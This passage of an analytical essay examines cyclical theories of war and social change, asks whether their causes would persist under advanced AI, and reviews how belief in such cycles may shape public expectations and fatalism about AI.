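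Modelski's global wars began in 1494, 1580, 1688, 1792 and 1914, and made Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States the leading powers in turn. The gaps between them are 86, 108, 104 and 122 years. Adding the average gap to 1914 gives 2019 for the next war, with a 95% prediction interval from 1966 to 2072. The list is also debatable because it omits the Thirty Years' War and the Seven Years' War, which was fought on several continents. In later work with William Thompson, Modelski expected the next contest for leadership to begin between about 2026 and 2030. He hoped the world could settle it less destructively than by war.

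In *Long Cycles* (1988), Joshua Goldstein connected war to Kondratiev's long waves. He found that the bloodiest great-power wars since 1495 tended to come late in an economic upswing. Growing production fills treasuries, so governments can afford bigger wars. The wars then cause inflation and drain the economy, which slumps until production recovers. Goldstein singled out the 2020s as the dangerous decade.

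Modelski and Goldstein both built long waves into their theories, with two for each period of leadership in Modelski's, so their agreement on nearly the same years is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Both forecasts also depend on where the 2020s fall in the wave, which is uncertain. If an upswing began around 2020, as Akaev and Korotayev forecast, Goldstein's mechanism points to the late 2030s or the 2040s. Conybeare's finding that war behaved as a random walk is a more basic challenge. By late 2026 no two great powers were fighting each other directly, though the decade still has three years to run.

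### Power transition theory

In 1958, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory, which explains war without assuming that it recurs on a fixed schedule. The theory holds that the international order is most stable when one country is far stronger than the rest. War becomes likely when a challenger grows faster, approaches the leader's strength, and is dissatisfied with the rules the leader has made. Researchers usually consider the risk high when the challenger has 80% to 120% of the leader's power.

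In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler studied the strongest powers from 1860 to 1975. They found that these powers went to war with each other only when a challenger was overtaking a rival, and then only about half the time. Those cases came from just a few wars, so they aren't independent. But the theory allows for peaceful transitions, such as when the United States overtook Britain. It can explain them by the challenger's satisfaction with the existing order, as long as researchers measure that satisfaction before the outcome.

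The timing depends entirely on relative growth. If a challenger starts with a share *s* of the leader's power and grows faster by *d* a year, it reaches a target share *q* after about ln(*q*/*s*)/*d* years. For a challenger that starts at 65%, this gives:

| Challenger's growth advantage | Reaches 80% | Reaches 100% | Reaches 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 21 years | 43 years | 61 years |
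| 2 percentage points | 10 years | 22 years | 31 years |
| 4 percentage points | 5 years | 11 years | 15 years |

A faster challenger enters the dangerous range sooner but also gets through it more quickly. If its growth advantage disappears, it never arrives.

Whether China is in the dangerous range depends on how its economy is measured. Dalio's book gives China 23% of world output and the United States 17%, after adjusting for differences in prices. That puts China at 135% of the American level, already past the range. Ferguson, without the adjustment, puts its economy in the "80% range", which would mean it has just entered. More recent figures at market exchange rates are nearer two-thirds, which would mean it hasn't got there yet. Economic output is only part of power in this theory, but forecasters can't use the theory to date anything until they choose a measure.

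### Friedman and the war with Japan

Forecasts that one country will overtake another can also fail because the challenger's growth stops. In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), George Friedman and Meredith LeBard predicted a military conflict between the United States and Japan around 2020. Japan looked like a serious challenger at the time, and by 1995 its economy was about 70% as large as America's at market exchange rates. The Japanese economy then stagnated, and Japan remained an American ally.

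Friedman's *The Storm Before the Calm* (2020) describes an 80-year cycle in American institutions, with turning points in 1865, 1945 and about 2025, and a 50-year economic and social cycle, with turning points in 1876, 1932, 1980 and about 2030. Friedman expects the two cycles to converge and make the 2020s especially turbulent, before a new order restores stability in the early 2030s.

The convergence is less unusual than it sounds. By these dates, the two cycles also turned within 11 years of each other after the Civil War and within 13 years around the Second World War, compared with about five years now. Three turning points are little evidence for an 80-year cycle, and two of them are the ends of wars that Strauss and Howe also use. Friedman's forecast of renewal can be checked fairly soon, provided he doesn't count just any new president or economic recovery as the new order.

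### Where technology enters

Technology plays different roles in these theories, which affects whether they can predict anything about AI. Dalio lists invention among the forces that act on the Big Cycle, alongside money, domestic politics, foreign relations and acts of nature. He also counts innovation and technology as one of eight measures of a country's power, and in 2021 he scored the United States at 2.0 and China at 1.5 on that measure. But which country leads depends on the indicator. In his figures, China had 41% of the world's patents against America's 17%, while the United States had 32% of Nobel prizes against China's 2%.

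AI could push Dalio's cycle in opposite directions. Faster growth would make debt easier to carry and raise a country's power score. But Dalio warns in The Coming Great Conflict that favouring technologies that replace people is dangerous if most people don't benefit. He doesn't say how much extra growth would offset how much extra inequality, so the theory can't predict which effect would be stronger.

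Modelski sees technology as a source of leadership, with each world power getting ahead in new industries, such as cotton and railways for Britain or electricity and cars for the United States. This implies that the country that builds the leading AI industries should also lead the next world order. The prediction is clear, but it may take until the middle of the century to test. In Goldstein's theory, new technology affects war through the long wave, by helping to produce the growth that pays for it. Friedman thought the microchip had matured as a source of growth, as the car had before it, so an AI boom that runs on chips is harder for him to explain.

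In power transition theory, technology matters because it affects how a country's power grows. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that this makes the theory well suited to AI. Other scholars of the US-China rivalry tend to treat AI as a separate capability or as something that affects one sector, while the paper treats it as a general-purpose technology that changes the demographic, economic and political capacities from which power comes. Its argument is conceptual and doesn't estimate how large these changes would be.

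In the growth table, a challenger that grows two percentage points faster than the leader reaches parity in 22 years. If AI adds two points to the challenger's growth alone, parity comes in 11 years. If it adds two points to the leader's growth alone, parity never comes, and if it raises both countries' growth equally, the date doesn't change. The date therefore depends less on how powerful AI becomes than on how quickly the challenger can copy or buy it.

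## Whether the causes of past cycles would operate under advanced AI

In the farming societies that Goldstone and Turchin studied, wages fell because the population outgrew the land. Industry and better farming removed this cause of the cycles in rich countries. Turchin kept the theory by finding a different cause for the United States, wages growing more slowly than the economy.

The cycle that each theory describes would continue under advanced AI only if whatever drives it also continued. That depends largely on whether AI remains a tool that people direct or becomes able to do nearly all the work that people now do.

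| Cause of past cycles | If AI remains a tool | If AI can do nearly all work |
|---|---|---|
| Generations succeed one another in power | Intact | Matters less if AI systems make the decisions |
| People learn and reform institutions slowly | Mostly intact | Learning speeds up, lawmaking perhaps not |
| Wages rise when workers are scarce | Intact in most jobs | Gone |
| States need taxpayers and soldiers | Intact | Much weaker |
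| Governments repay debts from ordinary growth | Intact | Old debts shrink, new ones may not |

### Generations

Of the five causes, Strauss and Howe's is the most likely to keep operating under advanced AI. Whatever AI does, someone who is 20 in 2030 will be 60 in 2070 and will remember a different youth from that of younger people. AI could shift the ages at which people start work or retire, but probably not quickly. For example, people might retire later if they lived longer, but longer lives would require new medicines, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) notes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

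The mechanism faces two bigger threats. First, it depends on people born over about 21 years sharing the same formative events. If school and work changed completely every five years, children born in 2020 and 2035 would have little in common, and a generation would have no reason to last 21 years. Second, it depends on leaders acting on what they learned when young, and those lessons matter less if AI systems make many of the decisions in companies and governments. Narayanan thinks that letting AI own and run companies would be catastrophic for democracy even if the AI were well behaved, and hopes that policy can prevent it. If policy does, generations will keep succeeding one another in power, but that succession never closely determined when past Crises happened.

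### Wages

In the older secular cycles, hardship eventually eased because war and disease made workers scarce, so employers had to pay them more. English wages rose for about a century after the Black Death. If AI could do most jobs, a shortage of workers would no longer raise wages this way, because employers could rent more computing instead. Zeytoon-Nejad describes AI as "synthetic labor" that companies can replicate almost instantly. If an hour of AI work costs $5, an employer has little reason to pay a person $30 for the same work, even when few people apply.

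If advanced AI kept a shortage of workers from raising relative wages, the cycle would stop but the hardship would continue. In Turchin's model, pressure keeps building while relative wages stay low, so a country could stay in the dangerous phase until its government redistributed income. Anyone who expects calm to return because it did in earlier cycles is relying on a correction that AI may remove.

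There is little sign so far that AI is replacing human workers. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years. Employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. In software, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Even if AI did all the coding and debugging, each program would still need two-thirds as much human work, so output would have to grow by only half to keep everyone employed.

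The argument gets weaker as AI does more of the work. If people did only 1% of it, output would have to grow a hundredfold to require as much human labor as before.

### Taxpayers and soldiers

Ibn Khaldun's dynasties declined partly because they could no longer pay their soldiers, and Turchin's index includes state debt. AI would change where governments get their money. If workers receive 60% of GDP and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 20%, the government collects 26% of GDP. If the workers' share fell to 30%, it would collect 23%, and GDP would have to be 13% larger to raise the same revenue. Most governments could manage that. The political change is more serious, because a government that gets its revenue from a few large companies has less reason to listen to millions of workers.

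Revolutions often succeed because troops refuse to fire on crowds, as many did in Petrograd in 1917. Armed machines would not mutiny over pay or sympathize with protesters. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) write that mass surveillance may also permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, though they think this depends more on politics than on technology.

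Armies and police forces still consist of people. If that changed, a state could have a very high PSI and go decades without a revolt. The absence of revolt would then be poor evidence that the pressure had gone.

### Debts

The debt equation in the last section would still hold. In that section's example, with interest at 3.5% and growth at 4%, debt rises from 100% to 102.5% of GDP in a year. If AI added half a percentage point to growth, debt would rise to 102.0% instead of 102.5%, which is a minor difference. If growth reached 30%, the ratio would fall to 83% in the first year and below 50% within four, and the debts that worry Dalio would soon be trivial.

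Nobody would lend at 3.5% for long in an economy growing at 30%. If interest rates rose to match growth, the ratio of government debt to GDP would increase each year by the deficit before interest, as a share of GDP. Only the old bonds, issued at low fixed rates, would shrink relative to GDP.

Private debt crises would probably still occur in either case. They happen when people borrow against income that comes late or never comes. A company that borrows to build data centres can be right about AI and still go bankrupt because the revenue arrives two years after the loan is due.

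### Slow learning and "normal technology"

Perez's cycle depends on the decades people take to learn what a new technology is good for and to reform their institutions around it. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will involve the same delay, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects will take decades. Electricity and the internet are also normal in this sense, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor.

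They base the forecast on a sequence of stages, each with its own speed limit:

1. Researchers develop methods that give AI new capabilities.
2. Companies turn the capabilities into products.
3. People start using the products and learn what they can do.
4. Organizations, professions and laws change to make full use of them.

Faster progress at the first stage does little to speed up the fourth. Narayanan illustrates this with factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains took 40 years because owners had to put power wherever they needed it, rearrange the factory around the assembly line, and change how they trained and hired workers.

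Widespread access to AI can give a misleading picture of how much people rely on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but the distinction between having a tool and relying on it is still useful.

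More recently, Narayanan has emphasized reliability. In his team's tests, the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over about two years, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time might do the same 70% of tasks perfectly every time, in which case a company can hand those tasks over to it. But if the agent might fail unpredictably at any task, the company can't hand over the work.

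One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that AI might bring gains before workplaces reorganize. Factories had to change because an electric motor could only turn things, but AI that could read the manuals, use the existing software and ask colleagues questions might fit into a workplace much as a new employee does. Drop-in replacement failed for electric motors, as Narayanan says, but whether it fails for AI depends largely on reliability, which developers are trying to improve. Laws and clinical trials will be harder to speed up.

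Slow adoption is also not necessarily a cycle, since it can happen just once, as it did with electricity. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the delay in Perez's account will still occur with advanced AI, but their argument gives no reason to expect a crash, then reform, then a golden age.

Their position has shifted, mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. In the 2025 guide, they considered the field nowhere close to this and argued that outside bottlenecks would limit its effects even if it happened. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan thought recursive self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory, and defended the framework "unless and until" some such break with the past occurs.

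In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization that will measure progress towards it (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expect institutions to determine the pace. These revisions are sensible, but the forecast still depends on the question that most divides the three writers from their opponents.

### The case that growth accelerates

Those opponents start from a much longer history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, since 10,000 BCE. The basic equation is

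dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here *y* is GWP, *t* is time and *s* is a constant. Dividing by *y* gives the growth rate, *s·y^B*, which is constant if *B* is zero and rises as the economy gets bigger if *B* is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by 46%.

If GWP starts at *y₀*, the solution is

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The expression in brackets reaches zero at *t = y₀^(−B)/(sB)*, when output becomes infinite. For example, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, then 4. Infinitely many doublings would take 41 years in total, ending in about 2060.

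Roodman's full model adds random shocks and depreciation and estimates growth from the size of the economy rather than recent experience. Its median date for the economy reaching infinite size is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

Infinite output is impossible, as Roodman knows. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to world population, apparently in jest, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

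He takes his result as a sign of instability rather than as a prediction of a date. Output might leap upwards or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulation produced an implosion instead of an explosion.

The economic reasoning is stronger than the date. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36.

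The obvious objection is that growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating long ago. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman's model also fails some of his own tests, because growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and has been surprisingly slow since 1990.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the acceleration and the steady growth by a change in family size. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires a growing population. That makes the lack of acceleration since about 1880 unsurprising. But if output could once again produce more researchers, the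 same models would predict acceleration. AI that does research would make this possible, since money could buy chips to run more of it.

Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at the time, argued in the 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century* that even steady growth can't last. At 2% a year, the economy would grow in 8,200 years to about 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. He concluded that growth must speed up until it hits a limit, slow down, or collapse, and that the last few centuries are a very unusual period.

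This argument is sound, but it is consistent with the change taking thousands of years. Karnofsky relies on forecasts of AI to place the change in this century. The argument is still a problem for cyclical theorists, because the prices Kondratiev studied and the surges Perez described all come from that unusual period. A pattern that repeated four or five times during 250 years of fast growth may depend on the conditions that made the growth possible.

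### What the evidence of 2026 supports

The economy so far looks much more like Narayanan and Kapoor's account than like Roodman's. Output would have to grow by about 5.5% a year to double in 13 years from 2019, and it has grown by roughly 3%. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan put the share of working hours in which people used generative AI at between 0.5% and 3.5%. That estimate is from 2024 and the share must be higher now, but even heavy users have seen limited gains. In a later note, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether the people who use it are any better off.

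AI's abilities have advanced much faster than its economic effects. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Four months earlier, Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of human science. The proof counts against that judgment, but it fits better with his more general view. He expects AI to do best where its answers can be checked, and a computer can check a proof.

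Accelerating growth depends most on whether AI can do AI research, and the evidence on this is mixed. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

Whole projects are harder for agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Kapoor and colleagues also tested agents on open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

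The share of the work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast, and 99% to make it a hundred times as fast. Narayanan makes a similar point about an Anthropic chart of how much of its research the company delegates to AI. The highest level of automation on the chart was still at 0%, and he expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify.

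The same arithmetic also means a takeoff could look unimpressive until quite late. Going from 46% to 90% would make research about five times faster than it is now, and reaching 99% would make it ten times faster again. Economic statistics would show this only after the new systems had spread. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore good evidence against Roodman's timing and against a takeoff already well under way, but only weak evidence about the 2030s. Tests in which agents attempt whole research projects should give an earlier warning, and so far agents are failing them.

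### What to compare AI with

Base rates help only if we know which past events AI resembles, a difficulty statisticians call the reference-class problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed people's lives far more. They also mention nuclear weapons, which transformed war and diplomacy but had little effect on the wider economy.

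| AI belongs with | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, electricity and computers | Perhaps a dozen | Gains over decades, with growth near its present rate |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Two | A lasting jump in the growth rate |
| Nothing | None | None from history alone |

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats the choice between the first class and the others as the fundamental question about AI. Supporters of the first class often point to how people are adopting AI. The newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual arrival doesn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. This is a good objection, because the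 Industrial Revolution was gradual too, and the adoption of steam engines could have seemed boring in the Britain of 1790.

The second class poses the most serious problem for cyclical theories. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who describes the Industrial Revolution as a change after which "the old parameters no longer hold", and the length of a cycle is one such parameter.

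Some people think even this class is too modest a comparison for AI. When machines replaced muscle power, people could still earn a living with their brains. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks what would be left for them once machines replaced brains as well. Calling AI unprecedented doesn't tell us what will happen, though. Forecasters who do so have to reason from causes, without the confidence that a long list of past cases would give them.

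The forecasts are so far apart that averaging them doesn't help. World output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, and has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. Another tenfold jump would bring growth to 30% a year. After 20 years, the economy would be 1.8 times its present size at 3% growth and 190 times at 30%. Someone who gives 3% growth a 90% chance and 30% growth a 10% chance gets an average of about 21 times, which matches neither forecast. They would do better to plan for ordinary growth and watch for signs of much faster growth.

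The best sign is whether people are still the bottleneck. Railways and electricity made people more productive, but people still had to run them, improve them and invent whatever came next. As long as that is true of AI, the first class is a reasonable choice, and most of the causes of past cycles will keep operating.

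## What belief in cycles does to public expectations

Cyclical theories of history could change what people expect of AI and whether they try to do anything about it, even though few people who hear these theories ever see them tested. This effect is much harder to measure than the theories' popularity.

### How far the theories reach

Strauss and Howe's 1997 book predicted that the Crisis would end around 2026, so it got another round of attention when that year came. The paperback of Howe's sequel also came out in January. In June, the Israeli news site Walla announced in the headline of *התחזית המצמררת מ-1997* (2026) that America would reach a fateful crisis that year, although the book had forecast the end of one. Two days earlier, the Greek site hashmag.gr had run a similar story, *Ψυχρές προβλέψεις από το 1997 δείχνουν μια «κρίση»*, with a picture from the *Daily Mail*, so websites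 probably copied some of this coverage from each other. On 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, the conservative site RedState published Clark's *Is the Fourth Turning Upon Us?* (2026).

The audience for online "predictive history" is easier to count. The genre's best-known practitioner is Jiang Xueqin, a Canadian who taught history and philosophy at a Beijing school until this year. His YouTube channel has nearly three million subscribers and about 110 million views. Jiang became famous for predicting in 2024 that Donald Trump would return to office and that the United States would go to war with Iran. His interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, which included warnings about AI surveillance, passed seven million views in five days, according to American Community Media's *Forget the Pundits. “Professor” Jiang’s Forecasts Are Going Viral*. Jiang combines historical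 patterns with game theory, so these figures don't measure interest in cycles alone.

These figures measure reach, but they don't show whether viewers agreed or acted differently afterward. Isackson (2026) argues in *Locked Into the Loop* that nations now respond to media-driven frameworks such as Jiang's, a claim that view counts can't establish.

Anxiety may also lead people to cyclical theories, rather than result from them. An essayist on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog blamed "our crazy and dangerous moment" for his reading Howe, and wrote that he needed "some stronger medicine" than one damn thing after another. If frightened people seek out cyclical theories, believers will be more frightened than other people even if the theories have no effect on them. To measure the theories' effect, researchers have to present them to people chosen at random.

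### Why a cycle looks convincing

In psychology experiments, people asked to invent a random series of coin tosses switch between heads and tails too often, because long runs don't feel random to them. In 20 real tosses, a run of five or more heads or tails turns up about 46% of the time. Someone who finds such runs suspicious will also be inclined to see a run of bad years as a phase of history.

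Feeling powerless might make this worse, but the evidence is mixed. In 2008 Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported in *Science* that people who had just felt a lack of control were more likely to see images in random dots and conspiracies in coincidences. In experiments published in 2018, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tried several ways of reducing people's sense of control and found that this did not make them see more false patterns. The idea remains plausible and would explain why cyclical theories do well in troubled times, but it is too uncertain to rely on as an explanation for Howe's sales.

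### Who expects a trend to turn

More evidence exists on whether people expect a trend to continue or reverse. In 2001, Ji, Nisbett and Su, in *Culture, Change, and Prediction*, compared students at the University of Michigan and Beijing University. In their first study, 56 Americans and 63 Chinese estimated the chances of four changes:

| Possible change | Average Chinese estimate | Average American estimate |
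|---|---|---|
| A couple who have dated for two years break up after graduation | 60% | 40% |
| Two children fighting in kindergarten become lovers some day | 66% | 53% |
| A student from a poor family becomes rich | 43% | 22% |
| A school chess champion loses the next game to his strongest opponent | 53% | 29% |

The Chinese estimates were 19 percentage points higher on average, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. But every question was about a change, so a group that tended to give higher numbers would have produced the same result.

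The next study avoided this problem by making the probabilities add up to 100%. The researchers showed 48 American and 63 Chinese students 12 graphs, each with three points, and asked for the probability that the trend would go up, go down or stay level. One graph showed world economic growth slowing from 3.2% to 2.8% and then 2.0%. On all 12 graphs, the Americans gave a higher probability that the trend would continue than the Chinese students did. The gap was about 1.0 standard deviation for trends that were levelling off and about 1.3 for trends that were speeding up.

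That last difference matters for AI because people often see its progress on graphs that get steeper. Someone who expects trends to continue will take the steepness as a sign of more progress to come, while someone who expects reversals may take it as a sign that progress will soon reverse, and so prepare less for very capable AI.

The differences were smaller when students thought about their own lives. Ji and colleagues asked 181 Chinese and 140 American students to choose the curve that best matched their happiness over a lifetime, and 22% of the Chinese and 12% of the Americans chose one particular U-shaped curve. The Chinese students in the first study were also more inclined to consider someone wise for saying that bad luck could turn out well, or good luck badly. People in some places may therefore take a forecaster who predicts reversals more seriously than people in others do, regardless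 of how good the forecasts are.

Ji's research page at Queen's University describes the Chinese outlook as a "non-linear or cyclical theory of change". But a person who expects growth to pick up after a bad year expects only one reversal, not a repeating sequence of phases. That expectation may also be a good forecast, since a more ordinary year often follows an unusually bad one.

Comparisons between countries can't isolate the effect of a belief, because Chinese and American students differ in many ways besides that belief. In experiments reported in *Cultural Sharing in a Global Village* (2009), European Americans who had seen a yin-yang symbol predicted more change in stock prices and the weather. If a symbol can do this, a book about cycles presumably could too. However, psychologists have failed to reproduce many results of this kind from that period.

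### Expecting less warming

Global warming is a closer parallel to AI than chess or kindergarten, because most people have already heard the warnings about it. In *Dialectical Versus Linear Thinking Shapes People's Anticipation of Climate Change*, Li, Mei and colleagues (2021) call an outlook "dialectical" if it expects constant change, tolerates contradiction and sees everything as connected. They showed 83 Chinese students and 76 Americans the rise in temperature from 1880 to 2010, and asked them to choose a line predicting the following 50 years.

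About 65% of the Chinese participants and 82% of the Americans expected temperatures to keep rising. Almost all of the difference came from more Chinese participants expecting temperatures to level off, as about 12% of each group expected them to fall. The Americans were also much older, with an average age of 36 compared with 19, and the researchers had recruited them online.

Li and colleagues then ran a randomized experiment with 116 Chinese students. To encourage linear thinking, they asked half the students to name one main cause of getting a job at a company such as Huawei. The other half, the dialectical group, named three causes and drew the connections between them. All the students then extended the temperature graph by hand. In the linear group, 67% drew a rise, compared with 52% in the dialectical group.

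That result is weak because each group had only 58 people. The test across all three possible trends gave a *p* value of 0.082, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of people who drew a rise runs from about −2 to 33 percentage points. The study would have needed about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size it found. The task also had little to do with cycles, since a person can think of three connected causes of something without believing that every rise must be followed by a fall.

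In earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, people with stronger dialectical beliefs also reported fewer environmentally friendly habits, in both North America and China. The link was weak when the researchers pooled their samples. In a hypothetical shopping task, the Chinese participants chose slightly more green products than the Americans despite having stronger dialectical beliefs, although that difference could be due to chance. The strength of these beliefs in a country may therefore be a poor guide to how that country will respond to a danger.

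### Does believing in fate make people passive?

The nearest large body of experiments, which is about free will, gives little support to the intuitive idea that people who think the future is fixed will do less to change it. Typically, some participants read an argument that free will is an illusion, and researchers then check whether they cheat more or help less. Oliver Genschow and colleagues pooled 145 such experiments in 2022. They found that the arguments slightly weakened people's belief in free will but had hardly any reliable effect on what people did.

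This should make us cautious about claims that a book can turn its readers into fatalists. The evidence is indirect, though, because someone can believe in free will and still think nobody can stop AI. People may also respond differently to an abstract argument than to a story about the decade they are living in.

Warnings of disaster have a mixed record too. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening information made people considerably more willing to share a message on social media. But none of the 11 methods increased the amount of tedious work people did to have trees planted, and several reduced it. People might well share theories of a coming crisis in the same way, without acting on them.

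### What the surveys measure

In a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2025, most Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. Their sense of having little control may be accurate rather than fatalistic. For example, a job applicant usually can't stop an employer from using AI to sort applications.

People can reasonably doubt their own influence without being fatalists. One voter among more than 150 million is right to think that their vote will almost certainly not decide AI policy, but can still believe that a new law would make a great difference. If a pollster asks only "Can you influence how AI develops?", this voter and a fatalist will both answer no.

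A better survey would add a second question: "If governments, companies and citizens made different choices over the next ten years, how much difference would it make to how AI turns out?" Suppose 60% of people said they had no personal influence, but only 20% said that different choices would make no difference. Then at most a third of the people who said they had no influence would be fatalists. The rest would think that choices matter but that they personally have no say in them, a problem that political organization might solve.

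The available surveys from 2026 don't measure how belief in historical cycles affects public expectations about AI. *A record number of 18-year-olds are set to graduate into an economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Gallup poll of 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, which found that excitement about AI had fallen by 14 percentage points and hopefulness by 9, while anger had risen by 9. The rise in anger fits rather badly with pure fatalism, since people are usually angry because they think somebody could have acted differently, though they may also think that person will never listen to them.

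Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told graduates at the University of Arizona in May that he understood their fear "that the future has already been written". They booed him. His remark is only a guess about what graduates believe. Lichtenberg attributes young people's mood to much older problems, including housing costs and worse entry-level jobs, so their gloom about AI may not be mainly about AI.

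Technology experts expect a good deal of passivity as AI's role grows. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts to answer questions about the future, and 386 did. Of these, 56% said that once AI played a significantly larger role, it would influence, guide or control "nearly all" or "most" human activities and decisions. When asked how resilient people would be in the face of that change, 45% answered "a little" or "not at all".

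Many of the experts also wrote that people would passively accept AI's influence and so feel no need to be resilient. Anderson and Rainie don't say how many wrote this, and the respondents were not a random sample of experts. The experts' forecasts about other people also can't show what those people believe. When these experts worry about "complacency", they mostly mean trusting an AI system's answers too readily rather than assuming that history will turn out well.

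### Complacency, fatalism and preparation

A cyclical theory could affect people's response to AI in at least three ways.

Belief in cycles can reassure people that society will come through a crisis because it always has. According to *Publishers Weekly*, Howe argues that the present Crisis will probably leave behind stronger institutions, prosperity and "technological marvels". An enthusiastic reader of Strauss and Howe wrote online that "spring is coming, and I can feel it in my bones", and planned to wait a decade before reading the sequel, to have the benefit of hindsight. A reader who expected AI to follow the same pattern might see no need for safety rules, believing that society would fix whatever went wrong.

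The record doesn't justify that much confidence. Strauss and Howe list six completed Crises, and the country survived all of them. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With six successes, that is 7/8, which leaves a one-in-eight chance that the country doesn't survive the next Crisis. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the list leaves out countries that didn't survive their crises. The rule also assumes that the next crisis will be like the earlier ones, and people disagree about whether that is true of AI.

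But optimism about the past doesn't have to make people lazy. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert who answered Anderson and Rainie, thinks AI will "prove, once again, that we have the ability to rise to new challenges". Rising to a challenge takes effort, and people who believe that effort worked for earlier generations may be more willing to make it. Historical comparisons also don't always reassure people. Graduates at the University of Central Florida booed too when the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield told them that AI was "the next industrial revolution".

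People may also come to believe that the crisis must run its course. NPR Illinois' *Neil Howe says the 4th turning is here* (2024) described the theory to radio listeners as one in which each cycle ends with an "inevitable" fourth turning. The essayist on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog thinks any cyclical view involves some determinism and leaves less room for human agency. A reader who accepted this might be quite hopeful about the 2040s but see no point in trying to regulate AI in the 2020s, before the climax. They might expect the old institutions to collapse anyway and think only the new ones will be able to do the job.

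Third, people who expect a crisis may prepare for it. In its description of Howe's sequel, the publisher says the book will show how the country, communities and families "can best prepare", and that every living generation will help decide how the crisis ends. In an excerpt published by Fortune (2023), Millennials have a "key role" in the crisis. A young person who took this seriously might be more likely to join a campaign about AI than one who saw history as a series of accidents.

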